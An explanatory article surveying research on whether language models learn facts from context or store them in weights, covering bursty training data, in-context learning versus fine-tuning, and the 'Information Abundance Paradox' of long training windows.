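More bursty sequences improved learning from context and weakened learning in the weights. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. The model trained on 1,600 characters memorised their labels much more slowly, even after accounting for each character appearing less often. Giving a character several possible labels, while keeping its label constant within each sequence, also improved learning from context, probably because it made memorised labels less reliable.

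When all characters were equally common, none of the models did well on both tests. They could do both when the frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do:

frequency of the character ranked r ∝ 1 / r

With 1,600 characters, the most common would then make up about 13% of examples, and the 1,000th most common about 0.013%. The models memorised the labels of common characters but never those of rare ones, and they could still learn new characters from context.

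Natural language has similar properties. An obscure person's name may appear 30 times in one article and almost nowhere else, so a model gains more from learning to copy facts about that person from the article than from storing them. "Paris" appears in so many documents that storing facts about the city is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues studied image labels, so their results show that such data can produce this division, but not how much of the division it explains in large language models.

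*In-context Pretraining* (2023) trained models on ordinary text, with related documents placed in sequence so that earlier ones were more likely to help predict later ones. On two tests where the prompt conflicted with knowledge learned in training, these models followed the prompt more accurately than models trained in the standard way.

### Reading a text and training on it

A model can draw different conclusions from the same text depending on whether the text is in its prompt or its training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting all the documents, or a large sample of them, in its prompt.

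The first test used the invented celebrities from the original study of the reversal curse. The model had to choose which of four people matched a description, but the training text had always put the correct person's name before the description. The model was almost always right when the whole text was in its prompt. After fine-tuning on the text instead, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It chose the wrong names because they had appeared after descriptions in other training sentences, while the right name never had.

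A larger test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. If the text said that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, the model had to conclude that gruds are rony. The model again did better with the text in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it, but the advantage was smaller. This time fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, probably because related facts also pointed to the answer. Neither method did well when the only fact the text gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

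Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from its prompt to improve its training data. They gave a model the documents, had it write rewordings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text worked about as well as having the original text in the prompt, and often better. The new sentences followed from the original documents, but including them trained the model directly to predict each conclusion.

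Training on varied restatements of a fact can help even when they don't spell out the conclusions that follow from it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found that a model trained repeatedly on one statement could recall the fact but was much worse at applying it or combining it with other facts. Training on varied restatements and questions consistently helped, but more repetition did not.

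The comparison by Lampinen and colleagues covers one model, and fine-tuning on a small collection differs from the original training, where a fact can appear in thousands of contexts.

### The Information Abundance Paradox

If useful context reduces the pressure to store facts, training with longer contexts could leave a model with less knowledge in its weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the Information Abundance Paradox. They tested it by training models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million weights on books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Every book had at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer training window contained more of the same book rather than unrelated documents. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, in windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens.

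Performance first improved with window length and then declined. Accuracy peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens both on multiple-choice questions without supporting documents and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Next-token prediction was best at about 8,192 tokens. The pattern held for all four model sizes and for two other ways of encoding position.

However, the best window also depended on the length of the test text:

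| Test | Average length in tokens | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (prediction) | 28 | 512 |
| LAMBADA (prediction) | 88 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN (prediction) | 504 | 8,192 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |

Another possible explanation is that models trained on long windows get little training on short texts. In a 2,048-token window, 6% of predictions have fewer than 128 tokens of context, compared with only 0.4% in a 32,768-token window. A model trained on long windows might therefore do worse on short questions even if its weights contain just as many facts. Also, many of the multiple-choice questions test common sense rather than specific facts.

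### Relevant documents during fine-tuning

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the amount of context roughly constant. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Eight one-sentence "documents" came before every question. None, four or all eight were about the question's subject and supported the right answer, and the rest came from another subject.

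They then tested the models on new questions with no documents, eight helpful documents, or eight misleading ones. The table shows how accuracy differed between models trained with zero and eight relevant documents, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | No documents | Helpful documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.6% → 23.2% | 47.7% → 73.8% | 25.6% → 8.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.6% → 37.0% | 68.5% → 79.6% | 32.2% → 17.7% |
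| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% → 49.1% | 81.2% → 87.8% | 39.0% → 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6% → 55.9% | 84.1% → 89.7% | 41.5% → 23.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.7% → 58.4% | 86.3% → 89.8% | 43.0% → 28.5% |

Training with relevant documents made every model better at using helpful documents and much easier to mislead. Performance without documents fell less, and the drop was not statistically significant for the 8B model.

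This is good evidence that relevant context teaches a model to rely on context. It is weaker evidence about storage, because the test questions weren't in the fine-tuning data. The models must have learned most of the facts needed to answer them during their original training. Fine-tuning may have made the models less likely to use those facts without removing them from the weights.

### What the weights need to hold

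Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a result about how much information the weights need. Let I(k, ρ) be the smallest amount of information about a task that the weights can hold while keeping the expected loss at or below ρ, given k tokens of context. If a longer context of m tokens contains the shorter one, then

I(m, ρ) ≤ I(k, ρ)

A model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and make the same predictions from the same weights as before. The minimum therefore can't rise, but it may fall if the extra tokens are useful.

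Suppose a model must give the birthplaces of 1,000 people, each born in one of 1,024 equally likely cities. One birthplace takes 10 bits, so without help from the context the weights need 10,000 bits to get every answer right. If a longer context always states the birthplaces of 600 of these people, the weights need only 4,000 bits. The theorem gives only this minimum, and training could still store all 10,000 bits in the weights. The minimum also leaves out the general machinery the model needs to find and copy answers from the context.

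The researchers divided the average gradient size in the feed-forward layers by that in the attention layers. Gradients determine how much each training step changes the weights. The ratio fell as the training window grew, at all four model sizes. In fine-tuning, it was also lower with eight relevant documents than with none, in all 20 combinations of model and subject.

Smaller gradients in feed-forward layers don't prove that those layers store fewer facts, and attention layers can store facts too. In a more direct test, either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers of the three smallest Qwen3 models were fine-tuned alone, using relevant documents. Accuracy after training only attention was 2 to 9 points higher than after training only the feed-forward layers when the models were given helpful documents, and 6 to 12 points lower when the documents were misleading. Without documents,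 it was 2 to 3 points lower, but that difference was significant only in the 4B model.

More context doesn't always have this effect. In another experiment, very small models learned four kinds of rule with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. With more examples, the models relied on them more for operations on binary digits and strings of letters, but not for digit arithmetic or a simple cipher. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to depend on context when learning to use it is easier than learning to store the rule.

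### How far the result extends

The largest model trained from scratch had 750 million weights, and the 10 billion training tokens came from four passes over the same 2.5 billion tokens of books. Commercial models are far larger and train on trillions of tokens, mostly in short windows. They also see important facts in many documents. Some of these documents don't state the fact before the model has to predict it, so storing it in the weights still improves the model's predictions.

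Uzunoglu and colleagues found some signs of the same problem in larger models. Long-context versions of Phi-3 and Olmo 3, with 4 to 32 billion weights, did significantly worse than the short-context versions in 20 of 23 comparisons on standard tests. But the long-context versions had also had extra training on different data, so the longer window may not be the cause.

Training a model on 32,768-token windows, each made of 2,048-token pieces from 16 different books, could separate the explanations. The windows would be just as long, but most of the earlier text would be irrelevant. If accuracy without documents returned to the level of models trained on 2,048-token windows, useful context would be the likely cause of the decline. If accuracy stayed low, the cause would more likely be the models' lack of practice with short texts.
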